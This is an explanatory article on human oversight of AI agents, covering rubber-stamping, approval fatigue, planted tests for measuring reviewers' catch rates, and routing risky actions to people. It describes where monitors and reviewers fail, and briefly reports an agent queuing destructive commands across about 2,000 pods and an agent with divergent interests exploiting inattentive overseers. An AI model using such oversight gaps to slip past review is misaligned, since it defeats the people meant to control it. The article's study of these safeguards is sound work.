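# Human oversight of AI systems when the overseer is inattentive or does not respond

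## The ways an overseer can be absent

Human oversight of an AI system is any arrangement under which a person approves, watches, corrects or stops what the system does. Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes it a central safeguard for high-risk systems, and many commercial products ask users to confirm an action before the software takes it. These safeguards depend on a person reading what the system proposes and answering in time, which often doesn't happen.

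The difficulty is greatest with AI agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages. Suppose a company's agent maintains its servers overnight, with one engineer on call. The agent restarts crashed programs, deletes old files to free disk space, installs updates and changes settings. It takes 200 actions a night, and 2 of them are harmful, but nobody knows beforehand which.

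The company is the *principal*, the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts. The *agent*, here a piece of software, proposes and takes the actions. The term comes from economics, where the agent is usually a person, such as a manager who works for shareholders. The engineer is the *overseer*, who reviews the agent's actions. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, distinguish the principal from the human operator who approves or takes over on its behalf, and both from the people the actions affect, such as the company's customers. With a coding assistant, one programmer is often both principal and overseer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, concentrate on this double role, in which the same person wants the task finished and has to judge whether each step is safe.

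A *sign-off* is a recorded approval that the overseer must give before the agent takes an action. If no answer arrives, a *default rule* determines whether the agent proceeds, stops, holds the action, or passes the request to someone else. Two measures of how well this arrangement works are the *review rate* (p), which is the probability that the overseer examines a request before its deadline, and the *catch rate*, which is the share of harmful proposals that the overseer stops.

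Suppose the engineer examines half of the requests, chosen without regard to their content, and recognises 80% of the harmful ones she examines. Then p = 0.5 and her catch rate is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. On average, of the 2 harmful actions a night, she stops 0.8, examines but misses 0.2, and never examines the remaining 1. What happens to that one depends on whether she approves it unread or leaves it to the default rule.

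### No answer, no review, wrong evidence

An *unresponsive overseer* gives no answer before the action is due. Suppose an agent asks permission at 2:40 in the morning to restart a database whose disk is nearly full, but the engineer is asleep with her phone on silent. If the agent waits, the disk fills and the database stops. If it goes ahead, it may interrupt a backup. Whoever wrote the default rule has in effect made the decision, perhaps months earlier and with some other case in mind. Agents routinely need this kind of help. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stops of its own accord, Anthropic attributes 11% of the stops to a need for approval or confirmation and another 12% to missing credentials or access. Those figures come from interactive sessions, where a user is usually nearby. An agent that stops for the same reasons at night may get no reply until morning.

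On another night the engineer is awake and has approved 140 requests in a row, all of them harmless. Request 141 would delete a folder of old log files that also holds the only copy of the month's invoices. She approves it in two seconds. This is *rubber-stamping*, approving a proposal without examining it, and someone who does this is an *inattentive overseer*. In economists' terms, she keeps formal authority, the right to decide, but the agent has real authority, effective control over what happens. Mitchell and colleagues call it "approval fatigue" when users have confirmed so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to them. This fatigue can be severe. The software developer Simon Willison reports a test with 1,053 paid participants in which only 13.6% refused a planted dangerous command.

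In the last case, the engineer makes a real effort, spending ten minutes on one request. The agent plans to delete backups more than 30 days old. She checks the plan against company policy, finds it sensible and approves it. The command that the agent then runs, which she did not review, has an error in its date filter and deletes the backups *less* than 30 days old.

Some skilled developers routinely supervise coding agents without checking the work itself. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise these agents. Many treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it had done, and took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One looked only at the plan and the end result, and said of the steps in between, "I don't care what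 it does in between." Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers, so the interviews can show that the habit exists among heavy users but not how common it is.

The developers took such shortcuts partly because they faced more code than they could read, and some pointed out that the shortcut is only as good as the tests. Zhu and Cai observe that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in a command, but a person who reviews hundreds of individual commands may miss the one that matters.

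When the overseer doesn't respond, the review rate falls and answers are missing from the log. Rubber-stamping lowers the review rate just as much, but the log is full of approvals. An overseer who examines the wrong evidence can have a review rate of 1 and a catch rate close to zero.

### Before, during and after the work

A person can oversee an agent by approving its work beforehand, monitoring it as it acts, and reviewing the results afterwards. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) connects these three stages with the engineer Thomas Sheridan's older theory of how people supervise automatic machinery. In Sheridan's theory, a supervisor plans the task and teaches the machine what to do before it acts, monitors it and intervenes when necessary while it acts, and learns from the result afterwards.

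Approval beforehand includes more than approving single actions. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, and drafted plans with it. Rubber-stamping is the most damaging failure for this kind of oversight. An unanswered request is visible, and a careful default rule can limit the damage, but a rubber-stamped approval lets a harmful action through and leads everyone downstream to believe that someone checked it. Zhu and Cai point out that if the agent asks only after doing something irreversible, the request is just a notification and the overseer has no control over the action.

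Under monitoring, the agent carries on unless somebody interrupts. Nobody expects an answer, so a sleeping engineer's silence looks the same as that of an attentive engineer who is satisfied. Non-response therefore does the most harm here, and this is also where people are least reliable. Baum and colleagues call monitoring the hardest of Sheridan's functions to perform well over time, because attention drifts and anomalies become familiar. They add that closely monitoring an agent's every step defeats the purpose of delegating the work. In interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, developers rarely watched their agents live, which the researchers suspect was partly because the tasks were small and quick. Developers who did notice a problem midway found it hard to steer the agent back, and one developer usually had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

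Usage data from Anthropic give a somewhat more favourable picture. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible for people who stay at the keyboard. But an interruption shows only that somebody was present for that turn, and 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user can notice without following the work. In the 91% of turns that experienced users didn't interrupt, they may or may not have been watching.

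A late response matters less when review happens afterwards, because nothing is waiting for it. The typical weakness of this kind of review is that the overseer relies on the wrong evidence. By morning the engineer has a summary that the agent wrote, a row of green test results and 200 log entries, and the summary is by far the quickest to read. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that every time they asked an agent to fix something, they had to review the whole result again, because it might have changed other parts too. And a review that finds harm helps only if someone can still undo it. Even a proper review won't bring back invoices that the agent has permanently deleted. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes this point in a legal context, noting that tools such as emergency switches and rollbacks may fail with agents that take irreversible actions.

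### Longer runs and more agents

An agent that takes 200 actions in an eight-hour night takes one every 2.4 minutes. If the engineer needs three minutes to review each action properly, she needs ten hours without sleep to review the night's work. With ten such agents, she would receive a request about every 14 seconds.

Run times have grown, although most runs are short. The median turn in Claude Code lasts around 45 seconds, according to Anthropic. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. These figures describe one product with a user nearby, so they probably understate run times in deployments designed to run unattended. A much larger figure often appears beside them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, of "at least" 16 hours for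 the model Claude Mythos Preview. This is how long a task would take a skilled person. It does not mean that the model ran for 16 hours, or that it could safely be left alone for that long.

Overseers are under even more strain when many agents work in parallel. According to company figures reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. A separate automated system reviews the record afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 a week reach a person, or one in 2,000 of those flagged. No one can approve every action at that scale, so human oversight depends on whether the automated systems select the right transcripts.

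Human involvement is also less common in harder tasks. Anthropic examined individual actions that customers' agents took through its API and found some form of human involvement in 87% of actions in the simplest tasks, compared with 67% in highly complex ones. One likely reason is that complex tasks have more steps, which makes it impractical to approve each one. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see every safeguard its customers had built, so the difference between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone.

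### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The worry about absent supervisors is older than AI agents. The classic statement of it is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which describes industrial plants and aircraft where automatic controls did the routine work and a human operator stood by for emergencies. Bainbridge, a psychologist, argued that designers automate partly because they think the operator is unreliable, but then leave the operator with whatever they could not automate. This usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both tasks.

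Taking over a process requires skill, which decays without use, and an understanding of what the process is doing at that moment, which takes time to build. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must suddenly take over a process she has not been running has minimal information to act on. She also needs more skill than average, because she is taking over when something unusual has gone wrong.

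Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments that found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making the operator keep a written log is a traditional remedy, but it does not work well because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." She also warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, since they would then stop trusting it.

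Her most fundamental objection is that a person cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly. The company installed it because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so a person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. She concluded from all this that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

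Most of this also applies to the engineer on call, with the approve button in place of the written log. After sixty quiet nights, she no longer remembers how the databases depend on one another, and a request with a five-minute deadline leaves her no time to find out.

The vigilance finding fits less well because it concerns displays on which little happens, whereas the server agent may send the overseer 200 requests a night. Bainbridge noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice. The designer therefore risks having the agent send so few requests that the overseer loses touch with the system, or so many that she stops reading them.

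Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents erode the abilities that oversight requires, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". Some of their evidence comes from related activities, such as writing essays with a language model, and they describe some of the evidence as initial. Extending it to an engineer who supervises an agent for a year is an inference, though Bainbridge's argument makes it reasonable.

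### The designer's questions

Whoever sets up oversight for the server agent first has to find out whether anyone is actually reviewing its requests, which the approval log cannot show. Once the catch rate is known, the designer can decide which of the 200 actions deserve a person's attention. Some of those requests will still go unanswered, so the designer also has to decide whether the agent then proceeds or stops. Public authorities have long faced the same choice with applications that officials do not answer, and some laws treat silence as a decision after a deadline. The designer must also settle how the agent waits while a request is open, whom it asks next, and in what condition it can leave the servers if nobody responds.

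The cases so far involve an agent that only makes mistakes. An agent whose interests differ from the company's may benefit from an inattentive overseer, and the rules may then have to change. A related problem arises when shareholders or holders of voting tokens never vote, because the passive party is then the principal itself. The remaining question is what would make the engineer carry out a real review before she presses the button to sign off.

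## Testing whether the overseer is reviewing

The approval rate is very weak evidence of review, although it is the easiest figure to take from a log. If 1% of requests are harmful, as with the server agent, a perfect reviewer approves 198 of 200 requests in a night, while an engineer who approves everything unread approves all 200.

Knowing that the engineer sometimes refuses doesn't settle the matter either. Let h be the share of requests that are harmful, c the catch rate, and f the share of harmless requests that she refuses by mistake. Then:

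approval rate = h(1 − c) + (1 − h)(1 − f)

Two engineers can have the same approval rate but very different catch rates, where the catch rate is the share of harmful requests an engineer refuses. Suppose each reviews 200 requests a night, two of them harmful, and approves 97%, which leaves six refusals. If one engineer refuses both harmful requests and four harmless ones, her catch rate is 1. If the other refuses six requests at random, the expected catch rate is 0.03.

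According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they do push back on some things. But people may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or want to add a requirement, and nobody would expect routine commands to deserve refusal that often.

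An approval rate also leaves out actions that run without anyone being asked. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and links 80 of them to settings that approve actions automatically. In 31 reports, the prompt told the user too little. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, and the user can't see that code by reading the prompt.

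### What to record, and what it proves

The company can record when each request arrives, when the engineer opens it and when she answers. Queue age is the time from arrival to answer, and time spent is the time from opening to answer. Many systems store only queue age, which is weak evidence of how carefully anyone reviewed the request.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the earlier and later parts of each person's record, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The longer times may not mean more careful review, because approvals also rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Yu and colleagues conclude that the code probably waited longer in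 the queue and got less active inspection.

The study favours habituation over justified trust as the explanation for the rise in approvals, but its evidence for this is limited. If the agents' code improved during the seven months, reviewers would also approve more of it and have less to comment on, and the study did not measure code quality directly. However, the rise tracked each reviewer's own experience more closely than the passage of time, which counts somewhat against better code as the explanation.

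The time an overseer spends on a request is more useful, mainly when it is very short. If a request takes a minute to read, an approval after two seconds shows that the overseer did not review it. After ten minutes, the overseer may have studied the request carefully or may have been away from the screen. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 55 programming students by planting wrong suggestions in a code-completion tool, such as one that would make a counter go down when it should go up. Students who looked at suggestions for longer accepted somewhat fewer of the wrong ones, but the correlation was weak (−0.26 on a scale from −1 to 1). The share of suggestions that a student accepted with a single keystroke predicted failure much better, with a correlation of 0.73. Part of that correlation is built in, since accepting a wrong suggestion is how a student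 fails.

Decision times are also hard to compare across interfaces. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers approve or refuse an agent's requests on one of four screens. With a conventional prompt, the median decision took 16.3 seconds and volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests. With a full log of the agent's earlier steps, the median was 38.6 seconds and volunteers approved 32.5%. With the same facts arranged around the action's consequences, the median was 33.2 seconds and volunteers approved 24.2%, although the improvement over the log could be due to chance. A longer decision may therefore reflect more scrutiny or just a worse layout, so the company should compare times only between similar requests on the same screen.

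Overrides, where the engineer refuses or changes the agent's proposal, show that she sometimes disagrees with it. A falling override rate can mean that she has stopped reading or that the agent has improved. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviewers spend longer on more complex requests and ask for more information when the stakes are higher. For the server agent, the log could record whether the engineer opened the list of files before approving a deletion. If she didn't, she approved it without knowing which files it would remove, though opening the list doesn't prove that she understood it.

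Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such records are a form of workplace surveillance and are subject to Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. An engineer whose manager ranks her by review time can leave each request open longer.

A *planted test* avoids much of this guesswork. The company mixes requests it knows are bad in with the real ones, makes sure they have no effect if approved, and records whether the overseer refuses them. The share she refuses is a direct estimate of her catch rate. Someone who refuses everything would have a perfect catch rate, so the company should also record how many harmless requests she refuses.

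*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a book-length guide, treats the effectiveness of any particular human checkpoint as unknown until the team using it has tested it. Part of the test checks whether the software around the person blocks every route to a refused action and requires the agent to get new approval if it changes an approved one. The guide recommends running such tests in a contained environment so that a planted deletion can't destroy real data.

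### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Anthropic ran a planted test before it made automatic review the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own projects in it. They knew they were being evaluated but did not know which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the dangerous command did not run either way.

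The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. An automated classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier had allowed. Neither stopped the remaining 110 commands.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue would produce this pattern, but Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group or whether it randomized the timing of the swap. People who click quickly may also reach their fiftieth prompt more often than careful people do, which would lower the late group's catch rate even if nobody got tired.

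Sampling error is small, since 143 out of 1,053 testers gives a 95% interval of about 12% to 16%. It is much less certain that the result applies to people at work. Anthropic commissioned the study, sells the product and published the result in support of a change to that product. The testers were in a mock environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they probably took less care than an engineer responsible for live servers. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, and the command was clearly dangerous, both of which should have made it easier to catch. The danger in the server agent's request to delete the log folder with the invoices in it would be much harder to spot.

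In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) finds the article's point about fatigue convincing but asks for independent confirmation of the part on attacks hidden in content that an agent reads. Outside researchers should also repeat the human result, ideally with engineers working on their own systems. For now, the result is good evidence that a stream of permission prompts can fail badly as a safeguard, but a company shouldn't use 13.6% as an estimate for its own staff.

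### Busy reviewers who miss the defect

Anthropic's study recorded only whether the tester approved the command. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recorded what people did before they accepted an agent's work, so it can show where a review goes wrong.

In one study, researchers gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. A coding agent wrote the solution to each. In each round, one solution was correct, one failed the automatic checks because of a defect, and one passed them despite a defect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers logged these actions, tracked participants' gaze with smart glasses and their heart activity with a watch, and asked them afterwards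 how confident they were and how thoroughly they had checked.

Participants fixed the defect in 28 (39%) of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results. They rarely failed for lack of effort, since in 65 of the 71 cases they did at least one check beyond the compulsory one. In 23 cases these checks were generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases participants tested something that the task requirements gave them reason to worry about, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. In 5 of those 35 cases, they didn't see what the evidence meant. They recognised the defect in the other 30 and fixed it in 26. The remaining 2 of the 28 fixes came by other routes.

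In one task the agent had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored refunds. A participant could rerun the supplied example repeatedly without finding this error, but entering one charge and an equal refund would reveal it immediately, because the total should be zero. An activity log would record both checks as test runs.

Participants' self-ratings were a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. In 34 of the 43 failed tasks (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more informative, but only relative to the same person's other ratings. Gaze did not reliably separate success from failure, and heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish them at all. Participants spent longer on tasks where they fixed the defect, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes where they missed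 it, though some of that difference may be the time it took to make the fix. Successful participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking, so a monitor that treats keystrokes as a sign of attention could rate them as less attentive than those who failed.

The catch rate ranged from 8% for a task about overlapping class times to 75% for the one about refunds, so the 39% average depends as much on these six defects as on these 36 people. The tasks were also short, and two out of three solutions were faulty, a far higher share than the server engineer faces.

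### Vigilance, complacency and ignored alerts

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals late in a shift. He had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in regular steps and report its rare double steps. Over two hours, they missed about one in six double steps in the first half-hour and about one in four after that. The half-hour limit that Bainbridge cited comes from this research.

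Reliable machines make inattention worse, an effect called automation complacency. In experiments that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993, people with other tasks noticed far fewer failures of an automatic monitoring system when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. If the server agent behaves well for weeks, the engineer has a reason to turn to other work.

Hospitals have a similar problem with prescribing software that warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Overriding an alert means carrying on despite the warning, so it corresponds to approving the agent's request. Many of these overrides are correct because many alerts don't matter for the patient, so the override rate, like the approval rate, cannot distinguish good judgement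 from habit. Changes in behaviour as the load increases are better evidence of fatigue. In a 2017 study cited by Mitchell and colleagues, Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians became less likely to accept reminders as they received more of them, especially repeated ones.

Unlike the signals in Mackworth's task, a request stays on the engineer's screen until she answers it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes vigilance experiments, where the signal soon disappears, from mammogram and luggage screening, where the image remains until the viewer moves on. The engineer's task is closer to screening, where people also miss rare targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. The share of the server agent's actions that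 are harmful is also 1%. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how this happens. When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there.

Most of the newer studies of AI agents show people far more bad requests than a real overseer would see, which matters when interpreting their results. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 34 people from outside the software industry approve or refuse each of 18 actions in a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants blocked 59.6% of those on average.

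| Study | Reviewers | Bad items among those shown | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 adults outside software | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 requests | 45% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects | 36 Python programmers | 4 of 6 solutions, 2 of them silent | 39% |
| Anthropic, one swapped prompt | 1,053 paid testers | 1 prompt per session | 13.6% |

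The catch rate was lowest in the study where bad requests were rarest, as expected from the screening research. But the studies also differ in their tasks, participants and definitions of a bad request. Yan's participants approved an unrequested call to the airport 88.2% of the time, possibly because they thought it was a good idea, but approved a public post about the user's travels only 20.6% of the time. None of the four studies varied the share of bad requests while keeping everything else constant, so they cannot show how much of the difference in catch rates is due to rarity. A company that wants a realistic figure should plant its tests sparingly among real requests.

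### How many planted tests are enough

Suppose the company plants one harmful request a night for 30 nights, and the engineer refuses 4 of them. The estimated catch rate is 4/30, or 13%. To see how far luck could have shifted this, a statistician can use the Wilson interval, which contains every catch rate c that is reasonably compatible with k catches in n tests:

|k/n − c| ≤ 1.96 × √(c(1 − c)/n)

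In about 95% of cases, chance produces a gap between the true rate and the observed rate no larger than the right-hand side. With k = 4 and n = 30, the condition holds for values of c from 5.3% to 29.7%.

That range is wide, but it may be narrow enough for a decision. If the company needs the engineer to catch at least half of the harmful requests, 30 tests are enough to show that she doesn't. They are too few to show whether she catches one in twenty or one in four, or whether she is better than a colleague who caught 7 of 30.

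More precise estimates need many more tests. For a margin of error m, the approximate number is n = 1.96² × c(1 − c)/m².

| True catch rate | Tests for ±10 percentage points | Tests for ±5 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 44 | 174 |
| 50% | 97 | 385 |
| 80% | 62 | 246 |

At one test a night, 97 tests take more than three months and 385 take over a year, by which time the engineer's habits may have changed. Detecting a decline also takes many tests. The company would need about 100 early in the night and another 100 late to have an 80% chance of confirming a fall from 17% to 5%, like the one among Anthropic's testers.

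Even if the engineer catches all n planted requests, her true miss rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. If she catches 30 in a row, she could still be missing one harmful request in ten. To show that she misses fewer than 1%, the company needs her to catch about 300 in a row.

It is better to spread the tests over many nights, at random hours, than to plant several requests a night. Planting several would produce results sooner, but tests on the same night are not fully independent, because an engineer who is exhausted at two o'clock is probably still exhausted at three. Hossain and colleagues note that treating all 960 decisions in their own data as independent would have overstated the precision. If m is now the number of tests per night and ρ the correlation between their results, n tests provide only as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With five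 tests a night and a correlation of 0.2, 30 tests are equivalent to about 17 independent ones. Five extra harmful requests would also raise the harmful share of the engineer's queue from 1% to 3.4%, making the faults easier to find than usual.

The type of planted request matters as much as the number. An obviously destructive command, which anyone who read it would refuse, measures the review rate p. A subtly faulty one, such as a deletion with a reversed date filter, measures whether the engineer both reads the request and understands it. If she catches 50% of the obvious requests and 20% of the subtle ones, she reviews about half of her requests and recognises about 40% of the subtle faults in those she reviews (0.2 ÷ 0.5). The company would have to fix these two problems differently, because the first is a lack of attention and the second a lack of evidence or skill. This calculation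 assumes that she reviews both types equally often, which is false if something in a request prompts her to review it.

### When reviewers learn to recognise the tests

For years, airports have tested baggage screeners by projecting stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-ray pictures of passengers' bags and recording whether the screeners report them. Many airports, following EU rules, retrain screeners who score too low. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) sampled 600 of these images from a European airport where screeners detected 88% of the projected threats.

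Fifty-one professional screeners then rated how realistic the images looked. After correction for how the images were sampled, the ratings suggest that 34% had a visible flaw or an implausible scene. For example, an object might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where an attacker would be unlikely to put it. These problems affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat inside a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that the system still serves its purpose, since about two-thirds of the images looked realistic.

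Recognisable tests inflate the score. If the overseer recognises a share r of the tests as tests and refuses all of them, while catching the rest at her true rate c, then:

measured catch rate = r + (1 − r)c

In the worst case, if the airport's screeners recognised every flawed image as a test, their true rate would be about 82% rather than the measured 88%. The distortion is much larger for an inattentive overseer. An engineer who truly catches 13% of harmful requests but recognises half of the tests will score 57%, and her manager would conclude that she reads most of what she approves.

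*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners, compared with the 12% implied by the projected-image tests at the European airport. The two figures come from different places and methods, so it is unclear how much of the gap arises because screeners can recognise the tests. Even so, a good score on planted images is weak evidence that screeners would detect a real bomb.

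An engineer can recognize a planted server request if it names a folder that doesn't exist, arrives at the same time each night, or lacks the usual record of earlier steps. The company can reduce this risk by adapting requests from its own past incidents and using each only once. Telling the engineer about a test straight afterwards may also make her briefly more careful, so another test soon after may overstate how well she usually reviews. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

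Real requests contain no such clues, so the company can check the results from its planted requests by having a second person carefully re-examine a random sample of the real requests the engineer approved and refused. This is slow because harmful requests are rare. If there are 2 a night, finding 30 means re-examining about 3,000 requests, which takes 150 hours at three minutes each.

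## Choosing which actions need a person's approval

An overseer has limited attention, and every request uses some of it. If the engineer can give the server agent 30 minutes a night and a proper review takes three minutes, she can review ten of its 200 actions. The company needs a rule for choosing those ten and deciding what happens to the other 190.

It should also check whether her time is enough for the result it wants. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, derives the smallest share of an agent's work that someone must review to reach a quality target. Let q be the share of actions that are harmless before any correction, T the target share after correction, and d the share of harmful actions that the reviewer recognises when she examines them. Then:

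minimum share to review = (T − q) / ((1 − q) × d)

For the server agent, q is 0.99. Suppose d is 0.8 and the company wants to cut harmful actions from 2 a night to 1, so T is 0.995. The engineer would have to review 62.5% of the actions, or 125 a night, which would take over six hours. If the company will accept only one harmful action in five nights, T is 0.999 and the formula gives 112.5%, so she could not reach that target even by reviewing every action.

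The formula applies when the overseer picks actions without regard to their risk. Reviewing ten well-chosen actions can be as effective as reviewing 125 random ones if the ten include 62.5% of the harmful actions.

### Sorting actions by what they could do

The company can start by listing the kinds of action the agent takes and describing each by its effect, because the text of a command does not reliably show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clean-up command that removes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another. A file inside each project controls what the command does. The company then scores each kind of action on severity, reversibility, reach and novelty.

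Severity is the worst harm an action could plausibly cause. Anthropic graded harm in real coding sessions on a scale from 0 to 10, where overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

Anthropic's scale also includes whether someone can undo the harm. Scoring reversibility separately is more useful to a designer, because the company can often change how reversible an action is. If the agent moves old files to a holding folder for 30 days before deleting them, a mistake like the one with the invoices takes a few minutes to fix, and the engineer no longer has to approve each clean-up. A holding folder doesn't help with anything that leaves the company's machines, such as an email or a password sent to an outside service.

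An action's reach is the number of machines, customers or colleagues it affects. Stopping one stuck process is routine. But in one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a server cluster runs software. It also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran.

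Novelty is how little experience the company has with an action on a given target. The company's estimate of risk is less reliable for a new action, though the action isn't necessarily harmful. Changing the agent's underlying model makes even familiar actions partly new.

Together the scores give a rough expected loss for each action: the probability that it is harmful, multiplied by the cost of the irreversible damage. Suppose permanently deleting backups has a 2% chance of being wrong and would then cost $100,000, while a restart has a 1% chance and would cost $50. The expected losses are $2,000 and $0.50, so either estimate could be off by a factor of ten without changing the order. If some reviews take much longer than others, the company should rank actions by expected loss per minute of review. It should also give lower priority to any action that the engineer can't judge from what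 is on her screen, since asking her would take time and catch nothing. Such an action needs a test or a different reviewer.

For the server agent, the result might look like this:

| Action | Severity | Can someone undo it? | Reach | Novelty | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a crashed program | Low | Yes, in seconds | One program | Happens nightly | Runs, with spot checks later |
| Move old logs to a holding folder | Low | Yes, for 30 days | One server | Happens nightly | Runs, with spot checks later |
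| Install a routine update | Medium | Yes, from a saved copy | One server | Happens weekly | Automated check |
| Change network rules everywhere | High | Only while the servers are reachable | All servers | Rare | Engineer |
| Delete backups permanently | High | No | Whole company | Monthly | Engineer |
| Change the agent's own permissions | High | Perhaps too late | Whole company | Never needed | Blocked |

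An action that could cause a rare disaster can still rank too low if someone underestimates the disaster's probability, so some actions should go to a person whatever their rank. Under Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, organisations should define the decision points that require human approval. The framework lists four triggers: high stakes, irreversible effects, unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits the user has set.

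The company must then compare the number of requests with the number the engineer can review. If the triggers produce 40 requests a night and she can review ten, sending her all 40 only hides the shortage of review time. The company can instead make more of the actions reversible, remove some of the agent's permissions, postpone work until the day shift, or pay for another reviewer.

People will also disagree about the scores. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label the same 125 actions. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one 87. Overall agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The reviewers were simulated, so the figure is only a proxy for human disagreement, but it is a good reason to write the scores down and have one person settle them before the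 agent starts work.

### When more requests make review worse

If reviewers never made mistakes, it would be safest to ask them about nearly everything. Turan labelled the 125 actions, many of them chosen to be hard, as safe (42), in need of approval (52) or too dangerous to allow (31). A language model scored the risk of any action that simple rules couldn't settle. Turan set the penalty for a needless request at 1 and for letting a forbidden action run at 50. The policy with the lowest penalty sent almost every action to the reviewer.

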